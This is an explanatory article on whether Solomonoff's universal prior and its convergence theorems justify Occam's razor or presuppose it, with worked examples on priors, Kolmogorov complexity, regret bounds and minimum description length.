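# Does Solomonoff induction justify Occam's razor or presuppose it?

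## Background on Occam's razor, prior probability and computation

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff set out in papers in 1960 and 1964. It predicts the next item in a sequence of data by combining the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these combined forecasts converge to the true probabilities under a broad condition on the source of the data. Because the method favours short programs and its forecasts provably converge, some of its advocates hold that it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Critics reply that the theory assumes a preference for simplicity, or makes an equivalent assumption, from the start.

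### Two readings of the razor

The razor is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the philosopher Elliott Sober traces the idea from Aristotle to Isaac Newton, who defended it in an unpublished manuscript on the ground that God created the laws of nature. In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a probabilistic version, in which simpler equations should start out with higher probability.

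In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry, the philosopher Alan Baker distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor. The methodological principle is that scientists should adopt the simpler theory as their working theory, and the epistemic principle is that they should believe it. An engineer who fits a straight line to a dozen measurements because a line is easy to calculate with and to correct follows the methodological principle, and she need not think that the world is linear. Showing that this habit is useful is enough to defend it. A defender of the epistemic principle has to explain why the simpler theory is more likely to be true. As Sober remarks, people find simple theories easy to understand and beautiful, but this does not show that simplicity bears on truth. Only the epistemic principle needs the kind of justification that Solomonoff's theorems might supply.

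"Simpler" is also ambiguous. A theory can be simple because it has few and concise principles, or because it posits few kinds of thing, and the two often conflict. Astronomers posited an unseen planet, Neptune, which let them avoid complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Solomonoff's theory measures the length of descriptions, which is much closer to conciseness, so an extra planet counts against a hypothesis only as much as it lengthens the description.

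### Why prediction needs a prior

Suppose a device has printed ten 1s in a row. The hypotheses "always 1" and "1 until step ten, then 0" both fit this record. They disagree about the eleventh symbol, and the first ten give no basis for choosing between them. David Hume argued in 1739 that no reasoning leads from observed to unobserved cases unless it already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Nelson Goodman added in 1955 that this assumption is not enough, because any data fit many patterns. The emeralds seen so far are all green, but they are also all "grue", which he defined as green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise.

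Bayesian inference handles the ten 1s by giving each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, its prior probability, and then revising it by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. Both hypotheses gave the ten 1s probability 1, so the rule multiplies both priors by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. A forecaster who considered only these two hypotheses and thought them equally likely now gives a 1 at step eleven a probability of 1/2. One who began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "always 1" gives it 0.99. The data have eliminated other hypotheses, such as "1 until step six, then 0", but the relative probability of the remaining two depends entirely on the prior.

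A forecaster who gives every possibility the same probability can't use past observations to predict new ones. For example, there are 2,048 sequences of eleven bits. If they are all equally probable and the first ten bits are 1s, two sequences remain, one ending in 1 and one in 0, each with probability 1/2. With longer sequences, the forecast for the next bit would be the same even after a million 1s. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that maps each of 19 numbers to one of the same 19, and that sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people guess that it sends 0 to 0, but 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

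Experience cannot supply the missing preference either. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that learning from earlier problems which kinds of function tend to turn up is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies. In their evolutionary version of the argument, each creature carries one fixed function and survives a day only if that function gives the right answer to that day's question. If the first population contains every function equally often, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

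A neutral prior also depends on which possibilities are treated equally. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible proportion of 1s as equally probable, which leads to his rule of succession: after n 1s in N trials, the next symbol is a 1 with probability (n + 1)/(N + 2). After ten 1s in ten trials, that probability is 11/12, whereas treating all sequences as equally probable gives 1/2. Both priors can be called neutral, yet they lead to very different predictions. According to Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior determined by reason alone.

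The prior therefore contains the forecaster's inductive assumption about which hypotheses get positive weight, and how much. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, whose *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) is a central text in this debate, describes the hypotheses with positive weight as the patterns that one is prepared to project into the future. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with weight zero stays at zero, however well it fits the data, as long as any hypothesis with positive weight still fits. Advocates of Solomonoff's theory largely accept this picture. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) compare the prior to the axioms that a mathematician adds to pure logic, since conclusions follow from the prior by Bayes' rule as theorems follow from axioms by the rules of deduction. Solomonoff proposed the universal prior, which is the probability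 that a general-purpose computer fed random bits outputs the data in question.

### Forecasts and log loss

The theory deals with one task. A forecaster sees a finite sequence of bits, states a probability for each possible next bit, sees the next bit, and repeats. A bit might record, for example, whether the next raven is black. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification, curve fitting and concept learning can also be recast as continuing a sequence, and that decisions depend on predictions.

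Log loss is a penalty for comparing forecasters. It is minus the logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and infinite if it was 0. Since probabilities multiply along a sequence and logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

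On the ten 1s, a forecaster who always gives 1 a probability of 1/2 loses 10 bits, and one who is certain that every symbol will be 1 loses none. A forecaster using Laplace's rule gives the successive 1s probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 10/11. Their product is 1/11, so the total loss is about 3.5 bits. If the eleventh symbol is a 0, the certain forecaster loses infinitely many bits, while the one using Laplace's rule loses about another 3.6.

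Bits also measure the length of messages, which is linked exactly to probability. For any assignment of probabilities, one can build a code that gives a sequence of probability 1/8 a codeword of 3 bits, one of probability 1/1,024 a codeword of 10 bits, and so on. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every prior favours what is short in some code, so every prior is in some sense a preference for simplicity. Anyone defending the razor therefore has to say which code counts and why.

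### Machines and computability

The relevant codes are computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that carries out one fixed algorithm. It reads some bits, calculates, and either halts with an output or runs forever. For example, a machine that doubles its input always halts, while one that searches for an even prime number above 2 runs forever. The Church-Turing thesis, which nearly all mathematicians accept, says that for every procedure we would call an algorithm, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out.

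A universal machine can simulate any other machine. It reads a code for that machine, followed by the machine's input, and produces the output the machine would have produced. A laptop running games for an old console works the same way, with the emulator as the code and the game as the input.

A function is computable if some machine returns its value for every input. If the value has endless decimals, the machine must approximate it to any precision requested. For example, π is computable because a program can calculate it to a thousand correct digits, or to any other number requested. A quantity meets the weaker condition of lower semicomputability if a program can produce better and better estimates of it from below. The program need not indicate how close those estimates are.

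The standard example is the halting probability, the chance that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another; otherwise their probabilities could add up to more than 1. We can estimate the halting probability by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ˡ whenever one of length l bits halts. If a program of 3 bits halts first and one of 5 bits next, the estimate goes from 1/8 to 5/32. The estimate rises towards the true value and never exceeds it. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that is still running will ever halt, so nobody can tell how far the estimate is from the true value.

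### Kolmogorov complexity

In the 1960s, Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure of simplicity based on these machines. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal machine and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the standard examples in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, and most of what the loop has to specify is the number 10,000, which takes 14 bits. The first million digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program generates them.

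Most sequences have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one sequence in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself, which for k = 10 is fewer than one in a thousand. The shortest program for a long record of fair coin flips is therefore almost certain to be about as long as the record. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the shortest program is shorter but still grows with the record, at roughly 0.47 bits per flip.

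The choice of machine or programming language changes all these lengths by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No program can compute them. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first number whose complexity is at least a million bits. That program would need only a fixed number of bits for the search, plus about 40 to specify "a million" in self-delimiting form. For a large enough target, the program would be far shorter than the complexity of the number it prints, which is a contradiction. A search can still approach the complexity from above by finding ever shorter programs, and an ordinary file compressor gives a crude upper bound. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover's line "You know, but you do not know you know" about the moment when the search has reached the true value.

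In any familiar programming language, "always 1" takes a shorter program than "1 until step ten, then 0", because the second program has to store the number ten and an instruction to switch. If the difference is 7 bits, and a prior halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit, then "always 1" starts with an advantage of 128 to 1, and after seeing ten 1s the forecaster expects another. A preference for short programs thus yields the prediction that nearly everyone would make, though this does not yet show that the prediction is right.

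### What it means to presuppose the razor

The objection that an argument for Occam's razor presupposes the razor can mean three things, some more damaging to the argument than others.

An argument is most plainly circular when its conclusion is one of its premises. For example, a writer might assign simple hypotheses a high prior probability and then conclude that they are probable. Such an argument gives nobody a reason to accept its conclusion.

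An argument can also use the rule it defends. Suppose someone reasons that simple theories have succeeded in the past, and that the simplest explanation of their success is that simplicity points to the truth. No premise states the conclusion, but the last step applies the razor. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished this kind of circularity from the first in 1953, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* entry defends it as unavoidable for basic methods. One can check memory only by relying on memory, and nobody can argue for the elementary rules of logic without using them. But bad rules can be defended in the same way. A counter-inductivist, who expects observed patterns to break, may argue that counter-induction will succeed next time because it has mostly failed so far. The entry answers that this record gives specific grounds to distrust counter-induction.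 That is fair, but it will persuade only someone who already learns from records in the ordinary way. Henderson reports that even defenders of such arguments claim little for them beyond a check on the consistency of beliefs one already holds.

The remaining possibility is that the argument is valid but depends on an assumption that itself needs support. Peter Strawson made this complaint in 1952 about attempts to justify induction by probability theory. He argued that the mathematics applies to the world only with non-mathematical assumptions, which then need to be justified. For example, the derivation of Laplace's rule is sound, but it treats events as independent draws from a bag of black and white balls in unknown proportion. William Stanley Jevons applied the rule to a person who sees a shark for the first time, with a pilot fish beside it, and got odds of 2 to 1 that the next shark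 will have one too. John Venn found it hard to take such a rule seriously, and asked, among other things, whether the ocean, the season and the species of shark also had to be the same.

A theorem of this kind is not circular in either of the other senses, and some philosophers think that nothing better is available. Colin Howson, whom Henderson quotes, held that inductive reasoning is sound "given appropriate premises" and that some premise about the world always has to come from outside. How much such a theorem achieves depends on how far its assumption is from its conclusion. If the assumption rules out very little, someone who doubts the razor may accept it and so learn something from the theorem. But if the assumption already includes a preference for simple hypotheses, the doubter has no more reason to accept it than to accept the razor.

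## Solomonoff's universal prior and what its theorems prove

### Random bits on a universal machine

The universal prior is defined using a monotone machine, which reads a stream of bits one at a time and writes another stream that it can never erase, so further input can only extend the output. Sterkenburg points out that, despite this restriction, monotone machines can calculate every function that ordinary Turing machines can.

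If a machine's input comes from fair coin flips, its output is also random, but usually with different probabilities. For example, one very simple machine, far from universal, writes 1s forever if its first input bit is 0 and copies the rest of the input to the output if the first bit is 1. Its output begins with ten 1s if the first flip gives 0, which has probability 1/2, or if the first eleven flips all give 1, which has probability 1/2,048. The total is slightly more than one half, whereas ten fair flips all give 1 with probability only 1/1,024. The probability that the output begins with eleven 1s is 1/2 + 1/4,096. A forecaster who uses this machine's output probabilities as a prior and has seen ten 1s therefore gives another 1 a probability of 2,049/2,050.

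Solomonoff's prior uses a universal monotone machine instead, which reads the code for any monotone machine and then imitates it. A program for x is any input that makes the universal machine write an output beginning with x. The program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it has the same effect. On the simple machine, for example, the input 0 is a minimal program for ten 1s, but 01 is not, because its first bit is already enough. Without this restriction, we would count the same coin flips more than once. The flips produce any given program of length l with probability 2⁻ˡ, so the probability that the output begins with x is

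M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p for x

and the forecast that bit b comes next is M(xb) / M(x).

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same sum by counting. They assume that some program of at most l bits governs the data, and they give every input of length l the same probability. A shorter program can be padded to length l with any bits, so it corresponds to several inputs. If l = 20, a 5-bit program has 2¹⁵ padded versions, which make up 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, of all inputs. This fraction is the program's term in the sum. A uniform prior over inputs of a given length therefore gives more weight to shorter programs.

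The shortest program for x contributes the largest term, so M(x) is high when x has a short description. In his 1971 dissertation, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, Levin (2010) showed that −log₂ M(x) is close to the length of the shortest program that returns any requested bit of x. The two differ by at most twice the logarithm of that length, plus a constant. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the logarithmic part of this bound is about 20 bits.

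Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964) introduced the idea of deriving prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. It presented four models of this idea but, according to its abstract, few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, gave the theory a rigorous mathematical basis, first in *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, a 1970 survey written with Alexander Zvonkin, and then in his dissertation.

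### Missing probability

Some inputs make a machine write a few bits and then compute forever without writing any more. Suppose we change the simple machine so that it reads a second bit after an initial 0. If the second bit is 0, the machine writes 1s forever as before. If the second bit is 1, the machine writes three 1s and then nothing more. The output now begins with 111 with probability 9/16. It begins with 1111 with probability 9/32 and with 1110 with probability 1/32, which add up to 5/16. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the machine stops writing after 111.

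A probability assignment that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure. An ordinary probability measure gives the two continuations of x a total probability equal to that of x, while a semimeasure may give them less. M is a semimeasure because a universal machine imitates every machine, including those that get stuck. We can't remove the inputs that cause this, because no program can determine in general whether a machine that has stopped producing output will ever produce more.

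One remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1. After 111, the changed machine assigns probability 1/2 to a 1 and 1/18 to a 0, and dividing both by their sum gives 9/10 and 1/10. Solomonoff rescaled M in this way at every step. Unlike M, the rescaled version can't be approximated steadily from below by a program.

### The prior as a weighted mixture

A second definition of the prior dispenses with the random input. We list a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every finite sequence, and give each hypothesis ν a positive weight w(ν), so that the weights total at most 1. The prior is the weighted sum

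M(x) = the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν in the class

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. A hypothesis whose shortest description takes 100 bits then has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Choosing which hypotheses to include is harder. Solomonoff considered all computable measures, which seems the natural choice. Each of them has a program, so there are only countably many and the weighted sum exists. But no program can list exactly these measures. If one could, the mixture would be computable, and we could use it to construct a sequence by calculating its forecast at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence would be computable, so the list would contain a measure that gives it probability 1, and the probability that the mixture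 gives to the next bit would have to approach 1. By construction, that probability never exceeds 1/2, which is a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal inductive logic.

Levin avoided the contradiction by enlarging the class to all lower semicomputable semimeasures, those that some program can approximate from below. He proved that these are exactly the semimeasures produced by feeding random bits to monotone machines. They are easy to list because each monotone machine is a finite set of instructions. For example, a machine that reads two bits at a time, writing a 0 if both are 0 and a 1 otherwise, yields a coin that shows 1 three times in four. The mixture over the enlarged class belongs to the class. We can approximate it as we approximated the halting probability, counting minimal programs for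 x instead of programs that halt. Putnam's construction no longer works, because no program can calculate the forecasts that the construction would have to defeat.

Levin had to include semimeasures to get a class larger than the computable measures, because every lower semicomputable measure (one that can be approximated from below) is computable. The probabilities that a measure assigns to the eight 3-bit sequences, for example, add up to exactly 1, so lower estimates for seven of them give an upper estimate for the eighth. With estimates from both sides, a program can bound its error, so the probabilities are computable.

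Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, regards semimeasures as mainly a formal necessity. Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the data end, but he objects that one could encode an ending in the sequence itself. He also notes that the mixture over computable measures converges to the truth just as well and loses no probability, though it is even further from being computable.

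The two definitions give exactly the same family of priors, one for each universal machine or choice of weights.

### Dominance and the regret bound

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. So for every hypothesis ν in the class and every sequence x,

M(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x)

This property is called dominance. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) call it the key to the theory's strong convergence results. It follows from the first definition. If the code for ν's machine is 100 bits long, the coin flips start with that code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the universal machine then produces x with probability ν(x).

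If a program can generate a sequence, some hypothesis ν predicts it with certainty and gives every beginning of it probability 1. By dominance, M then gives every beginning a probability of at least w(ν), however long it is. Levin proved that for every uncomputable sequence, the probability M gives to a beginning falls towards zero as the beginning gets longer.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities of x into total log losses and gives

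total loss of M on x − total loss of ν on x ≤ −log₂ w(ν)

The difference on the left is M's regret against ν. If ν has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this regret never exceeds 100 bits. The bound holds wherever the data come from, so one can also read it as a claim that M is optimal.

Bayes' rule explains why the regret is bounded. After each bit, it multiplies ν's weight by the probability ν gave that bit, divided by the probability M gave it. If M loses one bit more than ν on a step, ν's weight doubles. A weight that starts at 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can grow by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰, because it cannot exceed 1. M's total loss can therefore exceed ν's by at most 100 bits, at which point ν would have all the weight.

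The bound's usefulness depends on the amount of data. Suppose Laplace's rule of succession has weight 2⁻⁵⁰ in M. On a sequence of ten 1s, the rule loses about 3.5 bits, so the bound guarantees only that M loses at most about 53.5, while a forecaster who always assigns probability 1/2 loses 10. On a million 1s, the rule loses about 20 bits and M at most about 70, while that forecaster loses a million.

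### The 1978 convergence theorem

M can have low regret relative to ν and still predict badly, since ν may predict badly too. To show that M's predictions approach the true probabilities, Solomonoff assumed that the data come from a computable measure μ. For each possible past, μ gives the true probability of the next bit, which may be 0, 1 or anything between.

The proof compares M with μ itself. Because the regret bound holds on every sequence, it also holds on average over the sequences that μ might produce. The average excess loss cannot be negative at any step, because no forecast has a lower expected log loss than the true probabilities. Adding up the steps gives

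total expected excess loss of M over μ ≤ −log₂ w(μ)

The total adds up non-negative terms over infinitely many steps, so it can be finite only if those terms shrink towards zero. M's forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, which makes M reliable for every computable measure.

Convergence depends on the assumption that μ generates the data. On an arbitrary sequence, M may do better than ν at some steps and worse at others. Its gains could offset its losses indefinitely, keeping the regret low even if the two forecasts never converged. When μ is the true source, M cannot outperform it in expectation at any step, so expected losses are never offset.

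The theorem compares M only with the best possible forecaster, whose own loss may be large. On fair coin flips, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities loses one bit per flip. M learns to give each outcome a probability close to 1/2, so it also keeps losing about one bit per flip.

A finite bound on M's total expected excess loss is still a strong result. For a coin whose bias may be any number between 0 and 1, the usual Bayesian forecasters spread their prior over the whole range. Hutter reports that their total grows as about half of log₂ n over n flips, or about 10 bits by the millionth flip, apart from a constant. M's total stays finite for every coin whose bias is a computable number. Sterkenburg considers this less surprising given that there are only countably many computable sources, so each can have a positive weight of its own.

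### A source with a 100-bit code

Suppose the data come from a computable source with a 100-bit code, about the length of twelve typed characters. The source's weight is then 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the convergence theorem, M's total expected excess loss is at most 100 bits, however long the data continue.

Solomonoff stated his theorem in terms of squared error, the square of the difference between M's probability for a 1 and the true probability. His *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2008) restates the theorem as a bound on the sum of the expected squared errors over all steps, which is less than −½ ln w(μ). A standard inequality connects this bound to the one for log loss, since each bit of expected excess log loss allows an expected squared error of at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.3466. For the 100-bit source, the total is at most about 35.

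If the forecast is 0.6 and the true probability is 0.5, the squared error is 0.01. Since the total cannot exceed 34.66, at most about 3,470 steps can have an expected squared error of 0.01 or more. The limit grows in proportion to the length of the code, so a source that needs 1,000 bytes of code, or 8,000 bits, could have up to about 277,000 such steps.

*Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the same constant. The bound in Rathmanner and Hutter's treatise is twice as large, because they add the error on 0 to the error on 1. Solomonoff proved his theorem for the rescaled version of M, and Péter Gács later extended it to M itself. The weight w(μ) differs between the two, and the bound for the rescaled version can be much lower.

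These figures are averages over the sequences that the source might produce, so the error on a particular sequence could be larger. Hutter bounds the chance of this, measuring error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the predicted and true probabilities. For the 100-bit source, the expected total error is at most 69.3, and the chance that the actual total exceeds 89.3 is less than 1 in 22,000.

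For a deterministic source, such as a program that prints the binary digits of π, the guarantee doesn't rely on averages. Someone who knows the program predicts every digit with certainty and has zero loss, so if the program is 100 bits long, M's total loss is at most 100 bits. M loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

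The bound on total errors is sometimes far too pessimistic. Hutter imagines an endless repetition of a single picture that takes a million bits to describe. The bound allows almost a million errors, yet anyone who has seen the picture once or twice expects to see it again. So he gives a second bound on the errors still to come after n observations. Apart from a constant, their expected total is at most ln 2 times the sum of the complexity of the source given the data so far and the complexity of n. Both complexities are small after one picture.

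### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not establish a step after which the forecasts are always good. The 3,470 poor steps of the 100-bit source need not be the first 3,470. A program that prints 1s until step 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 0s from then on can have a short code, because the number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has a short description. Long before the switch, M assigns a probability close to 1 to the next bit being a 1, so its forecast at the switch is badly wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, because if the program has a 100-bit code, M must give the first 0 a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the loss on that bit counts towards the 100 bits. Solomonoff makes a similar point about a system that answers algebra questions until its errors are small and is then given linguistics questions. A source that covers both subjects has a longer description, which allows for more errors after the change.

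The forecasts also need not improve steadily. Solomonoff writes that the errors must decrease faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits seen, but the total error can be finite without this holding at every step. Suppose the error is 1/k² at step 2ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and zero at every other step. The total is less than 2, but nearly all the nonzero errors are larger than 1/n. Rathmanner and Hutter make the weaker claim that, on a computable sequence, the error falls below 1/n for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

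M's own forecasts have such peaks. After n 1s in a row, the probability it assigns to a 0 coming next is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This makes a 0 more probable after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, although both probabilities are very small. For most n, the probability is around 1/n, much as in Laplace's rule. In Levin's example, someone who knew only that the Sun had risen every day for 10,000 years would give it about one chance in 3,650,000 of not rising tomorrow.

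Guarantees for single steps are better when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as with coin flips. Hutter's bound on the expected error at step n is then proportional to the complexity of the source divided by n. For computable sources in general, he found only weak single-step bounds. A forecaster usually doesn't know the complexity of the source, so they can't calculate how much error remains.

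The theorems show that M's forecasts converge, but not that M identifies the true program. Hutter aims to predict the next symbol well without first finding the right model. Many programs produce the same output, so no data could distinguish them. For example, one program might print 1s directly, while another prints a 1 each time it checks that the next even number above 2 is not prime. If the first program is 20 bits shorter, it remains about a million times more probable, but only because of the prior. Likewise, before step 2¹⁰⁰⁰, only the prior favors "always 1" over "1 until step 2¹⁰⁰⁰, then 0". Convergence of the forecasts therefore falls short of the epistemic version of Occam's razor, at least where the razor concerns which of two theories is true.

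Finally, the convergence theorem does not apply to uncomputable sources. Its bound on the error is proportional to minus the logarithm of the source's weight in the mixture, and these sources have weight zero, so the bound is infinite. The regret bound still holds, and it is enough for some of these sources. If the bias of a coin is an uncomputable number, the estimates from Laplace's rule still converge to it as the flips accumulate. Because the rule is computable, M's total loss exceeds that of the rule by at most a constant. But there are also sequences that no computable forecaster predicts well, such as the binary digits of the halting probability. These digits are precisely defined, but no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n of them. M's total loss on them is at most a fixed number of bits lower than the loss from giving each digit probability 1/2.

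## The case that the theorems vindicate Occam's razor

Some leading advocates of Solomonoff's theory hold that its theorems prove, or nearly prove, Occam's razor. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, put the claim in terms of data compression. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, they note a common belief that the better a theory compresses known data, the better it predicts new data. Practice supports this belief, they write, but nobody had rigorously proved it. They set out to show that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for Solomonoff-style prediction.

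### Combining Epicurus, Occam, Bayes and Turing

In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2008) present Solomonoff's theory as combining ideas from Epicurus, Ockham, Bayes and computability theory.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that one should keep every explanation that is consistent with the observations. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat an example from one of his followers. Someone who sees a dead body from far away should consider poison, disease and attack all possible causes, because nothing visible from there decides between them. But if all consistent explanations were equally credible, a watch would be useless. When a watch shows one o'clock, it may be right, but it may also be two hours slow, or a friend may have set it forward as a joke. People believe the watch because the simplest explanation is that it is right.

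A strict reading of Occam's razor goes too far because it discards every explanation except the simplest. Vitányi and Li imagine a coin that lands heads either one time in three, with probability 2/3, or two times in three, with probability 1/3. A forecaster who keeps only the likelier hypothesis gives heads a probability of 1/3. The correct forecast weights both hypotheses by their probabilities and gives 4/9.

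Solomonoff's mixture gives every hypothesis some weight, as Epicurus required, and gives simpler ones more, in line with Occam's razor. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict well. Turing machines supply the list of hypotheses and a way to measure how simple each one is.

The razor is therefore one of the principles used to construct the prior, as Hutter acknowledges. He first "derives" the prior from these principles (the quotation marks are his), then justifies it by its theoretical properties and by examples. Any support the theory gives the razor has to come from how well the resulting forecasts perform.

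### The argument in premises

Sterkenburg rejects the argument for vindication but states it clearly. With the content of the theorems filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible data, and in that sense they favour simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's predictors converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case.
3. Therefore, predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

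The first premise follows from the definition of M, which gives more probability to sequences with shorter programs. Suppose the data so far are 01 repeated fifty times. If the next bit is a 0, a short loop still generates the whole sequence. If it is a 1, the program must also specify where the pattern breaks, so it is longer. M therefore gives the 0 a higher probability than the 1.

Sterkenburg adds that this preference must be unique to Solomonoff's class of predictors. Otherwise the premises would show only that some predictors that favour simplicity are reliable.

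The second premise is the convergence theorem, which requires only that the data come from a computable source. Hutter shows that good forecasts also lead to good decisions. Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and someone who knows the true probabilities of a 100-bit source has an expected total loss of one million. Someone who relies on the mixture instead has an expected total loss at most about 2.4% higher.

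This conclusion is about reaching the truth, so it would support the epistemic version of the razor as well as the methodological one. The argument also avoids the most obvious kind of circularity, because the theorem doesn't require the source to be simple. It applies to a source with a billion-bit code as well as to one with a 20-bit code. Someone who doubts that the world is simple might still accept that it is computable, and would then have a reason to use a method that favours short programs.

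Rathmanner and Hutter's padding argument is a second way to reach the same conclusion. They call the result "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor" because the argument derives the preference for short programs from an assumption of indifference.

Critics dispute two steps of the main argument. The first is "essentially every case", which covers only computable sources. The second is "favour simplicity", because they doubt that preferring short programs amounts to preferring simplicity or explains the convergence.

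### What "almost always" means

Li and Vitányi make their claim about compression for two tasks, choosing a hypothesis and predicting data. To choose a hypothesis, they use the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given that hypothesis.

For example, suppose someone measures 20 points on a parabola with small errors. A polynomial of degree 19 can pass through every point, but it has 20 coefficients, which take 200 bits if each needs 10. A parabola has three coefficients, which take 30 bits. It misses the points slightly, and recording the 20 errors adds 80 bits if each takes 4, for a total of 110. The principle selects the parabola. The polynomial of degree 19 has fitted the measurement errors and would probably predict new points badly.

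The principle is closely related to Bayes' rule. The most probable hypothesis maximises its prior probability times the probability it gives the data, which is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. This sum is close to the sum of the description lengths if each negative logarithm is close to the corresponding shortest description length. For the data, this holds only when they are typical of the hypothesis. A fair coin produces 1,000 heads in a row with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the negative logarithm is 1,000 bits, but "1,000 heads" can be described in about 17 bits, plus a constant.

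Such mismatches are very unlikely. Li and Vitányi (1997) write in *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length*, a section of their textbook, that compression is "provably optimal" except for combinations of hypothesis and data whose total probability vanishes as the sample grows, which is what "almost always" means.

The result about choosing hypotheses, however, gives a doubter little reason to accept the razor. It defines the best hypothesis as the one that Bayes' rule makes most probable, and Li and Vitányi make the prior match the description lengths by adopting the universal prior, which already favours simple hypotheses. The result about prediction is stronger evidence, because it compares the forecasts with the true source.

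Vitányi and Li, in *On Prediction by Data Compression*, add that the universal prior is provably as good as the true prior whenever the true prior is computable. Suppose the source is chosen at random, and a program can calculate each source's probability. A forecaster who knows these probabilities can weight the sources by them. The resulting mixture is computable, so M's total loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most a constant, even if complicated sources are more probable than simple ones.

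### Simpler truths are learned with less error

The argument also has a quantitative version. The bound on M's total error is proportional to the complexity of the true source, so M learns simple sources with fewer errors. The bound for a source with a 20-bit code is a fiftieth of the bound for one with a 1,000-bit code.

Hutter argues that no other reasonable prior does much better than the universal prior, where a reasonable prior is one that a short program can compute or approximate from below. If the program for another prior is 50 bits long, that prior can give the true source at most 2⁵⁰ times as much weight as the universal prior does, up to a constant factor. It can therefore lower the bound on total log loss by at most about 50 bits, however long the data continue.

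A counting argument shows that the larger errors on complex sources are mostly unavoidable. There are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences that start with 100 arbitrary bits and continue with 0s forever. Any forecaster's probabilities for the possible beginnings add up to at most 1, so it can give a probability above 2⁻⁹⁰ to fewer than 2⁹⁰ of them, or less than one in a thousand. On all the other sequences, its log loss is at least 90 bits. A forecaster can do better only on the few sequences whose beginnings it happens to favour.

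Vitányi and Li illustrate the advantage of betting on simplicity with a street hustler who tosses a coin for money. A passer-by suspects that the coin isn't fair but doesn't know what pattern to expect. She offers the hustler one dollar in exchange for 2^(1000 − K) dollars after the next 1,000 tosses, where K is the complexity of the resulting sequence. If the coin is fair, her expected winnings are at most one dollar, so an honest hustler has no reason to refuse. But if heads and tails alternate and the sequence has a 40-bit program, he owes her 2^960 dollars. She risks one dollar and doesn't have to guess the pattern in advance, because the bet pays off for any pattern that a program can exploit.

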